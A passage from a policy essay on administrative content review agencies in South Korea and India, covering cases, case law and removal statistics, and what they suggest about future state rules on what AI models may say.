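# Government content review agencies and what their record predicts for state rules on AI output

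## How content review agencies work, and what a state rule for AI output is

A content review agency is an administrative body that decides, without a prior court ruling, what companies should remove or block online. South Korea, India, Turkey, Australia, France and China each have at least one. The United States has no general agency of this kind, but its officials sometimes get similar results by pressuring companies. South Korea's system dates from the 1990s. Together, the agencies have dealt with millions of web pages, posts and accounts.

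More recently, governments have begun to write output rules, which are state requirements about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model must, may or must not say. In some cases, they have also begun to test models against these rules. Most output rules are too new to have much of a record, so the closest thing to evidence of how they will work is how content review agencies have handled posts.

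### The life of an order

In April 2009 the Korea Communications Standards Commission, then South Korea's internet review agency, decided that several articles on Choi Byung-sung's blog should be removed. Choi had been writing about "waste cement", his name for Korean cement, which he argued contained more waste material than foreign cement and therefore more asbestos. Park recounts the case in *Administrative Internet Censorship by KCSC*. He is a law professor and former member of the commission who openly opposes the system, so his characterizations need some discounting, but the sequence of steps he describes is a good template.

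An item usually reaches an agency through a complaint, a request from another part of government, or the agency's own monitoring. Staff then prepare a file. According to Park's figures from about 2012, some 40 people prepared material for a five-member subcommittee that met twice a week to rule on 1,000 to 2,000 sites, pages and accounts. He says each got less than a second, which is surely an exaggeration, but even if both meetings lasted eight hours, 1,000 items would get less than a minute each.

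Next comes classification: the agency has to fit the item under a heading in a statute. The Korean network law had nine headings, running from obscenity and defamation to classified information, with a last one for anything "aimed at or aiding or abetting a crime". The commission filed Choi's articles under defamation. A vote follows, and then a notice to a company. Which company depends on where the content sits. If a domestic firm hosts it, the firm can delete it; if it sits on a foreign server, the agency goes to the telecoms operators, who can only stop people inside the country from reaching it. Hence two kinds of binding instruction. A removal order requires a company to delete content or make it unavailable, and a blocking order requires it to make content unreachable within one country while it stays online elsewhere. (The Korean commission mostly used something formally weaker, a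 "corrective request" that companies almost always follow.)

Authors may not be told when their content is removed. In Korea, according to Park, only the company got a notice, and authors filed objections in fewer than one case in ten thousand. One 70-year-old man lost an entire blog of about 132 entries because roughly 30% of them praised North Korea. About half of the entries were photographs of his grandchildren, his own paintings and music, and his recipes. Park guesses that he would have deleted the political entries himself if asked.

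Choi did find out, and he sued. The Seoul Central District Court ruled against the commission in February 2010, and the Seoul High Court did so in May 2012. The first judgment took nearly ten months and the appellate judgment took three years, although the articles were about a live public controversy.

### Orders, requests and the threat to a safe harbour

An agency that wants content gone has three instruments, and they differ mainly in how much procedure they drag along with them.

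Because disobeying a binding order carries a penalty, the law tends to attach protections to such orders. A formal takedown in Korea would have required notice and a hearing before the commission acted, and then a second notice and hearing before a sister agency enforced the decision. Park calculates that if only 1% of affected authors turned up, the commission would face about 1,000 hearings a year.

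A "voluntary" request avoids all of this. The company is free to refuse, at least officially, so there is no order to appeal. The request may still come from the same officials, on the same letterhead, and concern the same content as an order would.

The remaining instrument is the safe harbour, a law that protects a company from liability for its users' content, often on condition that it removes content when notified. A host that ignores a notice isn't breaking an order, but it loses its protection for that content, and anyone the content harmed can sue the host as well as the author. This need not be a bad arrangement. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller points out that both the American copyright statute and the EU's Digital Services Act set out how notices work and let users contest mistaken removals. Vague conditions cause problems, though. Keller gives the example of SESTA/FOSTA,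 American legislation that removed part of the platforms' protection to fight sex trafficking. Platforms responded by taking down a good deal of lawful sexual content and discussion of sex work. This is called over-removal, which means the removal of lawful content by an agency, or by a company trying to avoid legal risk.

All three instruments rely on the company giving way, and it usually does. Suppose a post is worth *v* to the company hosting it. Refusing to remove it costs *c* in lawyers and staff time, and with probability *p* the refusal ends in a penalty *F*. The company keeps the post up only if

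*v* > *c* + *pF*.

For one post among millions, *v* is close to zero. Whether the post is lawful affects only *p*, so a company will take down even a post it is certain to defend successfully in court (*p* = 0) if the defense costs more than the post is worth. When Park was writing, no Korean company had ever challenged one of the commission's decisions in court.

In 2002, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down an earlier law under which a ministry could order content removed and operators who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The court saw a problem in what it described as a triangle of ministry, company and user. The ministry acts on the company, so the user, whose speech is at stake, is a third party who will struggle to take part in the proceedings or bring a case. The judges also predicted that companies would start policing users through their terms of service, even without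 a specific order.

Recent American events fit the same calculation. Facebook had reviewed a Chicago group that shared sightings of immigration agents, and Apple had reviewed Eyes Up, an app for videos of those agents. Both companies found nothing wrong, then removed them immediately after federal officials contacted them, as Goldman (2026) reports from the judge's ruling in the resulting case in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*. Americans use the term jawboning for official requests or threats that lead a company to restrict speech without a legal order. In November 2026 the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *VICTORY*, a notice from FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the case. But a court can only order the officials to stop and, as Goldman notes, cannot make Apple or Facebook restore what they removed.

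Companies rarely fight an order about cement, but they do fight when *v* is larger, for instance when the order would affect their users worldwide or set up a permanent channel for future demands.

### The legal yardsticks

Prior restraint is official suppression of speech before a court has found it unlawful. American judges treat it with particular suspicion, and the U.S. Supreme Court extended this suspicion to politely worded government letters in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963).

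Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its nine members wrote to book distributors on official stationery, naming titles that a majority of them found objectionable for readers under 18, but they had no power to ban, seize or fine. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 such notices. The commission thanked the firm in advance for its "cooperation" and mentioned that the police had the list too. In one notice, it added that the Attorney General "will act for us in case of non-compliance". A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein cancelled orders, collected unsold copies from the shops and sent them back. The list included *Peyton Place*, as well as a number of titles that the state's own lawyer later conceded were not obscene. In another notice, the commission recommended the list as a guide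 to "other similar publications not named", so Silverstein had to guess which other titles might get him into trouble.

The state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court disagreed, writing that "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and found that Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary. It held that the commission ran a system of prior administrative restraint, even though the books were already on sale. Publishers got no notice or hearing, no court reviewed the lists, nobody had defined "objectionable", and adults as well as children lost access to the books.

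Justice Harlan argued in dissent that any distributor who disagreed could have ignored the letters or gone to court, and that a caution would have been enough to correct the commission's overbearing tone. Distributors did have those options on paper, but the majority had explained in a footnote that they weren't using them because a distributor who loses a few titles does not lose enough to sue. The majority therefore let the publishers bring the case, since they had a financial stake in the particular books.

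The decision still allows officials to consult a distributor if they are really trying to help him obey a valid law. The law therefore distinguishes persuasion from coercion, a distinction the U.S. Supreme Court restated in 2024 in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. New York's financial regulator had allegedly offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that an official's conduct is coercive if a reasonable person could take it as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can qualify as easily as a threat of prosecution. Lower courts consider the official's tone and authority, how the recipient took the message, and whether it mentioned consequences.

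What would an acceptable system look like? The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) gives the most practical answer. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a Board of Censors. Freedman showed one without asking, and the state convicted him while admitting that the board would have licensed the film. In reversing the conviction, the Court set out what a censor must do to stay within the Constitution:

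- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected, and must either grant the licence within a short fixed time or go to court itself.
- Any ban before the court rules may only hold things as they are, for the shortest workable period.
- A final court decision must come promptly.

The justices reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would. They noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. One of those appeals took four months to reach a first ruling and six to vindicate the film, which the justices thought was too slow. Choi waited much longer. They also saw that a cinema has little at stake in any one picture, and that a distributor who can show it in most other states may not bother with Maryland. A company facing a blocking order in one small market is in much the same position.

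These rules apply only in the United States. Korean courts, for example, count only review before publication as censorship, so deleting a post afterwards does not trigger the constitutional ban. The most widely applicable standard comes from international human rights law, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified. It sets four requirements for restricting speech. A restriction must be legal, meaning that it rests on a published rule clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting reputations or public order. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would do the job, and proportionate, meaning that the damage to speech does not outweigh the gain. According to a United Nations report on freedom of expression, the government must show that a restriction meets all four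 requirements.

Agencies can usually name a legitimate aim, such as protecting a cement maker's reputation, so most of the argument is about clarity, necessity and proportion. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* goes further and urges states to let courts, rather than government agencies or companies, judge which expression is lawful. Taken strictly, this rules out all content review agencies, so *Freedman*'s list is more useful for telling a careful agency from a careless one.

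### Where a model's behaviour comes from

An author chooses the words of a post, but a language model generates a new answer each time from patterns it learned in training. Its developer can shape that answer at several points.

The first is the training data, the large body of text from which the model learns to predict what comes next. A developer can leave documents out, but the same facts appear in many places, and reversing the decision may mean retraining the model at great expense.

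In later training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or other models rate its answers and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how it declines certain requests and handles contested political questions.

System instructions are text that the company running the service places ahead of the user's conversation, usually out of sight, to direct the model's behavior. Someone can rewrite them in an afternoon. Filters are programs separate from the model, some as simple as a word list, that check the question or the answer and block it if it matches something forbidden.

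A refusal occurs when a model openly declines or evades a user's request. Outside observers often cannot tell which layer produced the refusal or whether a government was involved. If the applicable rule allowed the request, the refusal is an over-refusal, the counterpart of over-removal. The standard way to detect refusals and over-refusals is an output audit, in which testers give a model a set of prompts and score its answers against a rule.

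A company under pressure can also withdraw a product instead of adjusting it. Google's Gemma model had invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied that Google should shut the model down. Google disabled consumer access the next day without being ordered to, as Mchangama recounts in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*. Blackburn's complaint was serious, since the stories were false and about a real person, but disabling access also deprived consumers of every other answer the model could give.

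### Four kinds of output rule

The most familiar kind is a **ban on content**, which forbids the model from producing, for example, instructions for making a weapon or insults to the head of state. It resembles a removal order, except that it applies to sentences nobody has written yet. The company must predict what the regulator would object to, much as Silverstein had to for titles that were not on his list.

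How companies handle a vague prohibition therefore matters, and Keller tried a small experiment that bears on this. She asked a customised version of ChatGPT what a platform would have to keep from children under a draft American law, the Kids Online Safety Act. It named nine categories of speech, some of which the American constitution protects even for minors. Asked about risks to "civic discourse" under the EU's Digital Services Act, it recommended monitoring users' content proactively, although EU law has long forbidden governments to impose a general monitoring duty. A chatbot's legal advice is weak evidence of what companies do, but Keller argues that the answers were plausible and that a cautious compliance officer could easily reach the same ones.

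A **required stance or accuracy standard** requires a model's answers to be truthful, politically neutral, or loyal to an official position. These are very different demands, but for each one somebody has to decide what counts as meeting it. That is easy for a date or a chemical formula, and harder for elections. The Dutch data protection authority warned voters that several chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting advice tilted towards parties at both ends of the spectrum. Mchangama includes this warning among official efforts to shape what AI says. Yet it is reasonable for a public body to test whether a voting aid steers people wrongly, and a warning leaves the chatbot running. An order to fix the tilt would require agreement on where the political middle is.

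Under a **test before release** rule, the state or an approved tester runs an output audit, and the model reaches the public only if it passes. Maryland's film board is the obvious precedent. The questions in *Freedman* apply almost unchanged: who has to prove what, how long the tester may take, and whether a court can overrule a failing grade before the product is out of date. Whether a model's output is protected expression is a separate legal question, and the *Freedman* safeguards depend on the answer. China is the main example of such a system.

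Finally, a state can set a **condition of government purchase**, as the United States has done. The state announces that it will buy only models that behave in a certain way. Developers can still sell other models to other customers, and a buyer is surely entitled to specify what it is buying. But a developer that would rather maintain one model than two may give every customer the government's version.

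The agencies' history can bear on all four, within limits. It shows what officials do when a request is easier than an order, and what companies do when they face penalties for someone else's speech. Choi's articles came down because the host had little reason to defend them, the system did not require anyone to notify him, and the court's ruling came late. The Korean outcome is a fair guide to an AI rule's effects only where the rule reproduces those conditions. Some of them differ for chatbots, because an answer has no outside author to notify and the company is defending its own product. But a single answer to a single user matters about as little to the company as a single post.

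## South Korea: requests that companies almost never refuse

In June 1999, South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication ordered the removal of an online article that criticised President Kim Dae-jung's military decisions during a skirmish with North Korea's navy. The ministry acted under a law against messages that harmed "the public peace and order or social morals and good customs". The Constitutional Court struck that law down in 2002 as too vague. In 2012, the court upheld a successor system with a standard that was about as vague.

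### How a request got around the rule

In 2002 the judges objected to the wording of the ban as well as to the three-way arrangement between ministry, company and user. The ban's two phrases nearly repeated the Korean constitution's own clauses on limiting rights, so they gave citizens no more guidance than the constitution did. The law left the details to a presidential decree, and nobody could tell from the law what the decree would forbid. The judges accepted that legislators sometimes need indefinite terms. For speech, though, they held that a state that cannot write a clear rule must choose "under-regulation rather than over-regulation", in Park's translation. They made an exception for cases where the illegality is apparent from the material itself, such as child pornography or a breach of national secrets.

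The legislature did much of what the Court had asked. A 2007 amendment introduced the nine headings of illegal content, and the government split the ministry's work between two new bodies. The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), set up in 2008, would decide whether an item fell under a heading. The Korea Communications Commission would then issue the removal order and could have companies punished for disobeying it.

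The same overhaul let the KCSC make corrective requests about information whose review was "necessary for nurturing sound communications ethics". Such a request did not have to fit any of the nine headings, and it did not require an order from the regulator or the two rounds of notice and hearing in the formal route. When Park was writing, the commission had chosen corrective requests every time and had never made a formal removal decision.

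The commissioners still discussed the headings. In the "waste cement" case they settled on defamation, but then issued a corrective request, which legally rested on communications ethics.

The Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in 2012, in Choi's case and another about a consumer boycott. The Court read "sound communications ethics" together with the neighbouring provisions, to mean the material that provisions such as the nine headings already prohibit. On that reading, people can anticipate what the phrase covers.

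Park calls it a mystery how "ethics" can be clearer than "public morals", and he suspects that the facts made the difference. An article about a president's naval decisions could not have fit any category of illegal content, but the boycott and cement posts could be made to fit one, so by 2012 the commission seemed to be keeping to illegal content. The Court's reading saves the statute if the commission actually stays within the law's own prohibitions and somebody checks that it does.

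Park's examples suggest that the limit the Court relied on did not bind the commission in practice. The commission blocked a Twitter account called 2MB18NOMA because the name sounded like an insult to President Lee Myung-bak, and cited no statute. It removed, for violence, a Korean animation of an American webcomic in which a hippo stabs a crow for kidnapping his best friend, a train. It also removed pages from the blog of a primary-school pupil who had tried and failed to launch a projectile with black powder. In that case it did cite a law, noting that the boy had no explosives licence. Park picked these cases to embarrass the commission, and a few absurd decisions among tens of thousands do not give an error rate.

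### What the commission removes

The volume roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2023. The first two figures in the table come from Park. The American democracy organisation Freedom House reports the commission's own totals for later years in *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) and the 2024 edition of its country report, *South Korea*. The last row comes from Statista's *Number of governmental requests to restrict websites in South Korea*.

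| Period | Items | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 57,123 | 39,296 blocked on foreign servers, 17,827 deleted in Korea |
| 2013 | 104,400 | Blocked or deleted |
| 2020 | 196,081 | 161,569 blocked, 34,512 removed |
| 2023 | 220,403 | Blocked only |
| January to September 2024 | Over 234,000 | All requests |

Blocking rose from 69% of the total in 2012 to 82% in 2020. The commission increasingly asks telecoms operators to block foreign pages instead of asking Korean hosts to delete content.

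In 2012, drugs made up 35.3% of the items, gambling 33.6%, and obscenity and prostitution 19.6%, so nearly nine-tenths of the work had little to do with public debate. Defamation accounted for 8.6%, and the catch-all heading on aiding crime for 2.8%. Park considers these two headings the most open to government abuse. Together they still covered about 6,500 items that year, although many of those were presumably private quarrels or ordinary crime.

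Park compares these numbers with Australia's. An official there told him that the Australian Communications and Media Authority blocked only about 500 sites or pages a year. For 2012 the comparison works out like this:

- Korea: 57,123 items for 50 million people, or about 1,140 per million.
- Australia: 500 items for 22 million people, or about 23 per million.

That is 50 to 1. For 2013 the same sum gives about 92 to 1, which Park rounds up to 100.

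The ratio is correct, but the two agencies police different material. About 99% of the Australian authority's items were sexual, and more than half were child pornography, while most of Korea's concerned drugs and gambling. Counting only sexual material cuts the 2012 ratio to about 10 to 1, so most of the gap comes from the wider range of content that the Korean commission polices. The remaining difference is still large, and Park's comparison can't show how much of it reflects stricter obscenity rules and how much reflects over-removal.

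By 2023 the commissioners had even less time per item than in 2012. If the subcommittee kept to its two meetings a week, it faced some 2,100 items per meeting, and an eight-hour meeting would have left under 14 seconds for each. The commissioners must have been ratifying lists that staff had drawn up. The staff were stretched too. According to Asia Economy's *Choi Su-jin "YouTube Obscenity and Sex Trade Information Correction Requests Increased"*, the commission had 72 people monitoring the internet in 2024 and handled 137,904 cases in six months.

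The objection rate of under 0.01% means at most about ten objections for 2013. Park blames the lack of notice, and he must be partly right. But the owner of an illegal casino has little reason to write to a Korean commission when he can open another site, so objections to that part of the caseload would be rare even with perfect notice. The rate is therefore very weak evidence of how many removals were wrong.

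Companies rarely object either. A refusal could lead to the formal process, which carries up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $15,000). Freedom House adds that Korean courts favor companies that police their own platforms and may hold careless ones liable for what users post.

Foreign platforms have more room to refuse, and they sometimes do. Between January and October 2020, the commission sent 28,443 requests to Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which acted on 85% of them, according to Asia Economy's *24,000 Overseas Illegal Information Cases Deleted*. Even Telegram deleted about 90% of the 161 items it was asked about in 2023.

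The National Election Commission runs a separate system of deletion requests under election law. It detected 251,379 unlawful posts across four elections between 2022 and 2025, and 11,105 of them, about 4%, were still online when Jung Heeyong, a member of parliament, obtained the figures, as Asia Economy's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports. Jung treated the number still online as a scandal.

### Presidents, advertisers and an abortion website

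The president formally appoints all nine members of the KCSC, but the ruling party nominates six and the opposition three. On the five-member internet subcommittee, the split was three to two. A government's allies could therefore outvote its opponents on any post about the government.

The boycott case began in 2008, when members of a message board on the Korean portal Daum campaigned against three conservative newspapers. The papers had attacked the previous government's decisions on beef imports but now supported the same decision by a conservative government. The board's more than 50,000 members urged one another to boycott companies that advertised in the papers. On July 1, Daum deleted at least 58 of their posts at the commission's request. The commissioners in the majority accepted that consumers may boycott a newspaper. But they argued that boycotting its advertisers was a "secondary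 boycott" of the kind that the United States and Australia ban, so the posts were aiding a crime.

Within two months, prosecutors indicted 24 of the board's organisers. They attached the commission's decision to their applications for arrest warrants, using a "request" that nobody had been able to contest to support a criminal case. In February 2009 a Seoul court rejected the commission's theory and held that boycotting a newspaper's advertisers is a legitimate way to boycott the newspaper. It still convicted all 24, because the phone calls to advertisers had been too numerous and abusive, and the higher courts affirmed. Park objects that the prosecutors had charged them only with running the board. The commission was wrong about the law, but the campaign was more harmful than the deleted posts alone might suggest.

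Choi did better, winning in both courts. But his second win came in the same year that the Constitutional Court upheld corrective requests, so it did little to help later bloggers.

Under President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in 2022, the commission reviewed material about the president more often. In January 2024 it told internet providers to block 37 videos by a reporter who had been recording how late Yoon arrived at work. It cited national security, which could be a reason to block footage of a president's daily movements, but the videos also embarrassed him. A month later it acted against a satirical clip, labeled a "virtual" confession in its title, in which Yoon appeared to denounce himself. The police had asked for a review of the clip as defamatory, according to Open Net, an internet-freedom group for which Park speaks.

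The most serious allegation came from a whistleblower, who reported in late 2023 that the commission's chair, Ryu Hee-rim, had enlisted relatives and acquaintances to file at least 50 complaints about coverage by Newstapa, a left-leaning investigative outlet. Newstapa had reported on possible corruption in Yoon's earlier career as a prosecutor. According to Freedom House, the complaints helped justify an urgent review, and in November 2023 the commission fined four broadcasters a total of 120 million won (about $93,000) for using Newstapa's story.

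These were formal broadcasting sanctions, not corrective requests, and they count against a broadcaster at licence renewal. They exposed a weakness that also affects internet review. An agency that acts on complaints appears to be responding to the public, but if the whistleblower is right, its own chair could arrange the complaints.

The commission has also won in court. In 2021 it had providers block the whole website of Women on Web, a Canadian organisation that offers information and remote consultations on contraception and abortion. A court upheld the block about three years later, in May 2024. The case differs from Choi's because, according to Korean press coverage, the site delivered abortion drugs as well as publishing information about them. But the block also cut readers off from that information.

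Park thinks any removal by an administrative body before a court has ruled should count as censorship, even if the decision is sound. He argues that people already silence themselves for fear of a ruling that a court may later reverse, that officials will favour the government in disputes about it, and that they can retaliate through subsidies and licences. He adds that voluntary compliance does not excuse the KCSC, just as it did not excuse Rhode Island's commission in *Bantam Books*. The argument about bias is strong for the videos of Yoon but weak for an online casino, where the government has no obvious reason to distort the facts. A narrower remedy, such as keeping agencies away from speech about officials, would address much of the concern about bias.

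### The case for acting quickly

A court judgment that takes ten months is almost useless to a woman whose former partner has posted an intimate video. The commission made 42,407 corrective requests about digital sex crimes in the first seven months of 2024, according to Asia Economy. Asia Economy's *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase* reports that after a public outcry over sexual deepfakes that August, requests about them rose from 1,519 that month to an average of 3,789 a month for the rest of the year.

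Drug dealing content has also grown quickly. *Drug Trafficking Information Tripled in 2 Years* (Oh) counts 24,386 items in the first eleven months of 2022, compared with 8,130 in all of 2020. Gambling was still the largest category in the first half of 2022, at 27% of 114,052 items (Cha, *114,000 Internet Harmful Information Correction Requests in First Half of Year*). *국내 통신심의 제도 개선에 관한 연구* (윤, 2023), a review of the system's law and practice, argues that sex crimes, drugs and suicide content have raised problems that freedom of expression alone cannot explain, two decades after the Court praised the internet as a medium that promotes speech.

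This is a good reason for removing content quickly, but not for failing to notify the uploader, because an agency can have a video taken down in an hour and tell them the next day. An article about cement is also not urgent in the way that intimate images are.

Parliament went further in 2020, after the "Nth Room" case, in which men traded coerced sexual videos in Telegram chat rooms. It required larger platforms to compare each upload with a database of illegal intimate videos already identified by the KCSC. Platforms compare hashes, which are short codes computed from each file, and block the upload if the codes match. A company that fails to take the required measures risks a fine of up to 100 million won, and the people responsible risk up to three years in prison.

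The Constitutional Court upheld this system in October 2025. It acknowledged that checking every upload might discourage people from speaking, but held that the filter is not prior censorship, because it mechanically compares codes and no official examines the ideas in a video before publication. Open Net's *Regretting the Constitutional Court's Decision Upholding the "Nth Room Prevention Act"* (2026) argues that a censor's decision is still censorship when it is automated. The group accepts that the harm to victims is devastating, but worries that the same filters could later enforce the commission's vaguer standards.

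The Court has the stronger argument on intimate videos, since a match concerns a particular file that somebody has already reviewed. But a mistaken entry in the database would affect every platform at once. Kim (2026) reports that platforms removed about 141,000 illegal sexual items in 2025, 22.2% fewer than the year before, and that the government attributes the drop to filters that had stopped more than a million uploads.

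### The false-information law of 2026

A new body replaced the KCSC in October 2025. Meta's *South Korea* calls it the Korea Media Communications Standards Commission and reports that Meta restricted more than 750 items the commission had flagged, for regulated goods and alleged financial fraud. The companion regulator is now called the Korea Media and Communications Commission. A revised network law that took effect on July 7, 2026, gives neither body the final say on what is false.

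The law is enforced mainly through lawsuits against the people who post. According to *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* (Jung, 2026), people can be sued under it if they have posted at least three times in three months and have either more than 100,000 subscribers or more than 100,000 average monthly views. If they deliberately spread harmful falsehoods to gain an unfair advantage, which can include political influence, a judge may award up to five times the proven loss. The law exempts posts in the public interest and posters who had good reason to believe what they wrote.

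Platforms with at least a million daily users have to accept complaints about illegal or false content and adopt their own policies for handling it. The regulator named eight: Naver, Kakao, Nate, DC Inside, Google, Meta, X and TikTok. If they act on a complaint, they must notify both the complainant and the author, which by itself is a considerable improvement on the corrective request.

At a July briefing, Shin Young-kyu, a senior official of the regulator, said that even the new standards commission should not judge whether information is false, and that courts would develop the criteria case by case. Asked about satire, he said that platforms would decide first and courts would make the final decision. Platforms have no deadline for adopting a policy and face no penalty for failing to adopt one, according to *네이버·카카오·구글·디시인사이드 등 8곳, 허위조작정보 대상* (안, 2026). A platform that leaves up content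 already confirmed as unlawful can still face a surcharge, as Jung notes, and its chief executive can face prosecution if the platform defies a formal order.

The law therefore leaves the first decision to companies that don't want it, rather than to officials. Two days after it took effect, 서 (2026), in the newspaper comment *허위조작정보 근절법의 딜레마*, identified its weak point as the years that may pass between a platform's first decision and a court's last. More than 140,000 people had already signed a petition for repeal. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade group, wanted the law to spare platforms punitive damages and to stop the regulator from dictating individual decisions. Replying to a Republican protest in August, the regulator later said that the damages do not apply to platforms, as 홍 (2026) reports in *방미통위, 개정 정보통신망법 관련 美공화의원 서한에 "국적 차별 없다" 회신문 송부*.

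So far, the public record does not show the feared wave of removals. Naver and Kakao planned to send doubtful cases to the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'* (변, 2026) reports that KISO found none of its first 23 cases met the legal definition, which requires falsity, a particular purpose, and concrete damage to someone's rights or the public interest. By October, KISO had found three cases that did and asked its members to delete or block them. *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다* (변, 2026) reports that the National Assembly's research service doubts that a private body can keep judging such cases one by one.

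However, KISO reviews only the posts that platforms refer to it. These figures omit posts that Naver deletes without asking KISO, and over-removal would be most likely among those posts.

The standards commission has kept its corrective requests. 이데일리's *위안부는 사기극* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commission used them against four accounts that had spread some 9,000 posts mocking the "comfort women", whom Japan's wartime military forced into sexual slavery. The revised law then gave the commission a new category for illegal discrimination and hatred. 이데일리's *표현의 자유 위축 막아야* (2026) reports that in July civil-society groups, including Open Net and the national journalists' union, asked the commission for clear standards because they feared vague ones would lead to excessive censorship.

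An early test involved eleven Instagram and YouTube accounts that had been ridiculing Roh Moo-hyun, a former president who died in 2009, and insulting his family. Some posts merged his photograph with pictures of animals. The subcommittee postponed its decision in August, consulted case law and outside advisers, and decided in September that the hatred heading did not apply, because being a former president is not a "social status" under the law. It still blocked the accounts. *故 노무현 전 대통령 조롱한 SNS 계정 11개 접속차단 돼* (박, 2026) reports that the members relied on the accounts' persistence and on court rulings that insults to the dead can injure a family's feelings of remembrance.

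According to 김 (2026), in *'노무현 前대통령 조롱' SNS 첫 접속차단*, the commission voted unanimously for the block, which was the first of its kind. It classified the material as harmful, not illegal.

The new members took more care than their predecessors often had, and the posts were plainly cruel. But the Constitutional Court had upheld the corrective request in 2012 by reading it as a power over content that other provisions prohibit. Here the commission found that the posts did not fit the statutory heading, then used the looser power to reach the same result. Park had complained about almost exactly this more than a decade earlier.

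### Rules for AI-made content

Korea's rules on AI-made content have mostly concerned what people publish. A January 2024 amendment to the election law bans deepfake campaign videos for 90 days before a vote and requires labels on AI-generated campaign material at other times. Election officials can order violations removed, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. The 2026 false-information law also covers AI-made falsehoods. Shin said the law applies to any information that meets its definition, whether or not a machine produced it, and that platforms can hardly be expected to act where current technology cannot tell. One of KISO's first three positive findings concerned a fake newspaper, made with AI, that distorted the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising.

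The state has been more cautious about regulating the models themselves. In January 2025 the regulator announced plans for a guideline on protecting users of generative AI, a law with different duties for different types of AI, and a website where users could report risks. The guideline would cover how companies explain their services and what technical and managerial precautions they take, according to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025). The announced plan dealt with procedures and did not list what a chatbot must or must not say.

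The following month, the data protection authority halted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The 2025 edition of Freedom House's *South Korea* reports that the app returned two months later, after the company changed its privacy practices. The dispute concerned users' data, not the model's answers, but it shows that a Korean agency can get an AI company to change its product quickly by restricting access to it.

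Park wants to keep the government away from the training data too. In a December 2025 talk (Open Net, 2025), he warned that governments could use the idea of "sovereign AI", meaning models under national control, to justify censoring what a model learns from. He considers this less of a danger in Korea, where private companies lead development, than in Thailand. He does think developers should remove some material, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racism and sexism from Twitter. He suggests a law that might require developers to clean their data while forbidding the government to choose what they remove. Someone would still have to judge whether a developer had removed enough, and a regulator given that job could express its preferences through requests.

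## India: from secret blocking orders to a portal open to many officials

India has no single commission like South Korea's. One section of its Information Technology Act of 2000 lets the central government block content for a short list of reasons, after a committee of officials has examined the request. Since 2023, a much larger group of officials, including state police, has been getting content blocked under another section without a committee. This second route now handles far more content than the first.

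### Blocking by committee

Section 69A allows blocking orders to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries and public order, or to prevent incitement to certain crimes connected with these. Ordinary fraud, defamation and obscenity are not on the list. Rules from 2009 set out the procedure:

1. A ministry or state government sends a request to a designated officer of the central government.
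2. The officer tries to find the author or the company hosting the content, and gives them at least 48 hours to respond.
3. A committee of officials from several ministries examines the request and makes a recommendation.
4. If the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology approves, the company gets a blocking order. Disobeying it can mean up to seven years in prison.
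5. A separate review committee meets at least every two months and can cancel orders that fall outside the law.

In an emergency, the ministry can block content first and bring the case to the committee within 48 hours. Both committees consist entirely of government officials. The rules require requests and orders to be kept strictly confidential, so people may find that their post has been blocked but never see the reasons, which they would need to challenge the order.

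India's Supreme Court upheld this system in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), a case better known for striking down a different section that criminalized sending "grossly offensive" messages. The judges let Section 69A stand because its grounds were narrow, officials had to give written reasons, and the people affected had a chance to be heard (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*). They left the confidentiality rule in place, although it makes the reasons and the hearing much less useful.

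The ministry told parliament that it had blocked 2,799 web addresses under Section 69A in 2018, 3,635 in 2019, 9,849 in 2020, 6,118 in 2021, 6,935 in 2022 and 7,502 in the first ten months of 2023. A single blocked address can be an entire account. In September 2026, for example, the satirist Kumar Nayan asked the Delhi High Court to lift a Section 69A block on his X account, "nher_who" (Thapliyal, 2026, *'NehrWho' Moves Delhi High Court Against Blocking Of X Account*).

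### A notice that works like an order

Section 79 is India's safe harbour. Under clause 79(3)(b), a company loses its protection for a piece of content if it fails to remove it quickly after the government notifies the company that someone is using it to break the law. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court narrowed the clause because it worried that companies like Google and Facebook would have to judge millions of complaints. It held that a company has to act only on a court order or a government notification, and only for reasons the constitution accepts for limiting speech. The Court did not specify who in government could send a notification, or whether anyone had to hear the author first.

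Rule 3(1)(d) of India's 2021 IT Rules gave companies 36 hours to act on a government notification. In October 2023 the IT ministry directed central ministries, states and police forces to designate officers who could send these notifications. In 2024 the home ministry launched Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), an online portal that connects those officers to the companies. According to SFLC.in, a digital rights group that opposes the portal, Sahyog followed a Delhi High Court order on the need to reduce delays by platforms.

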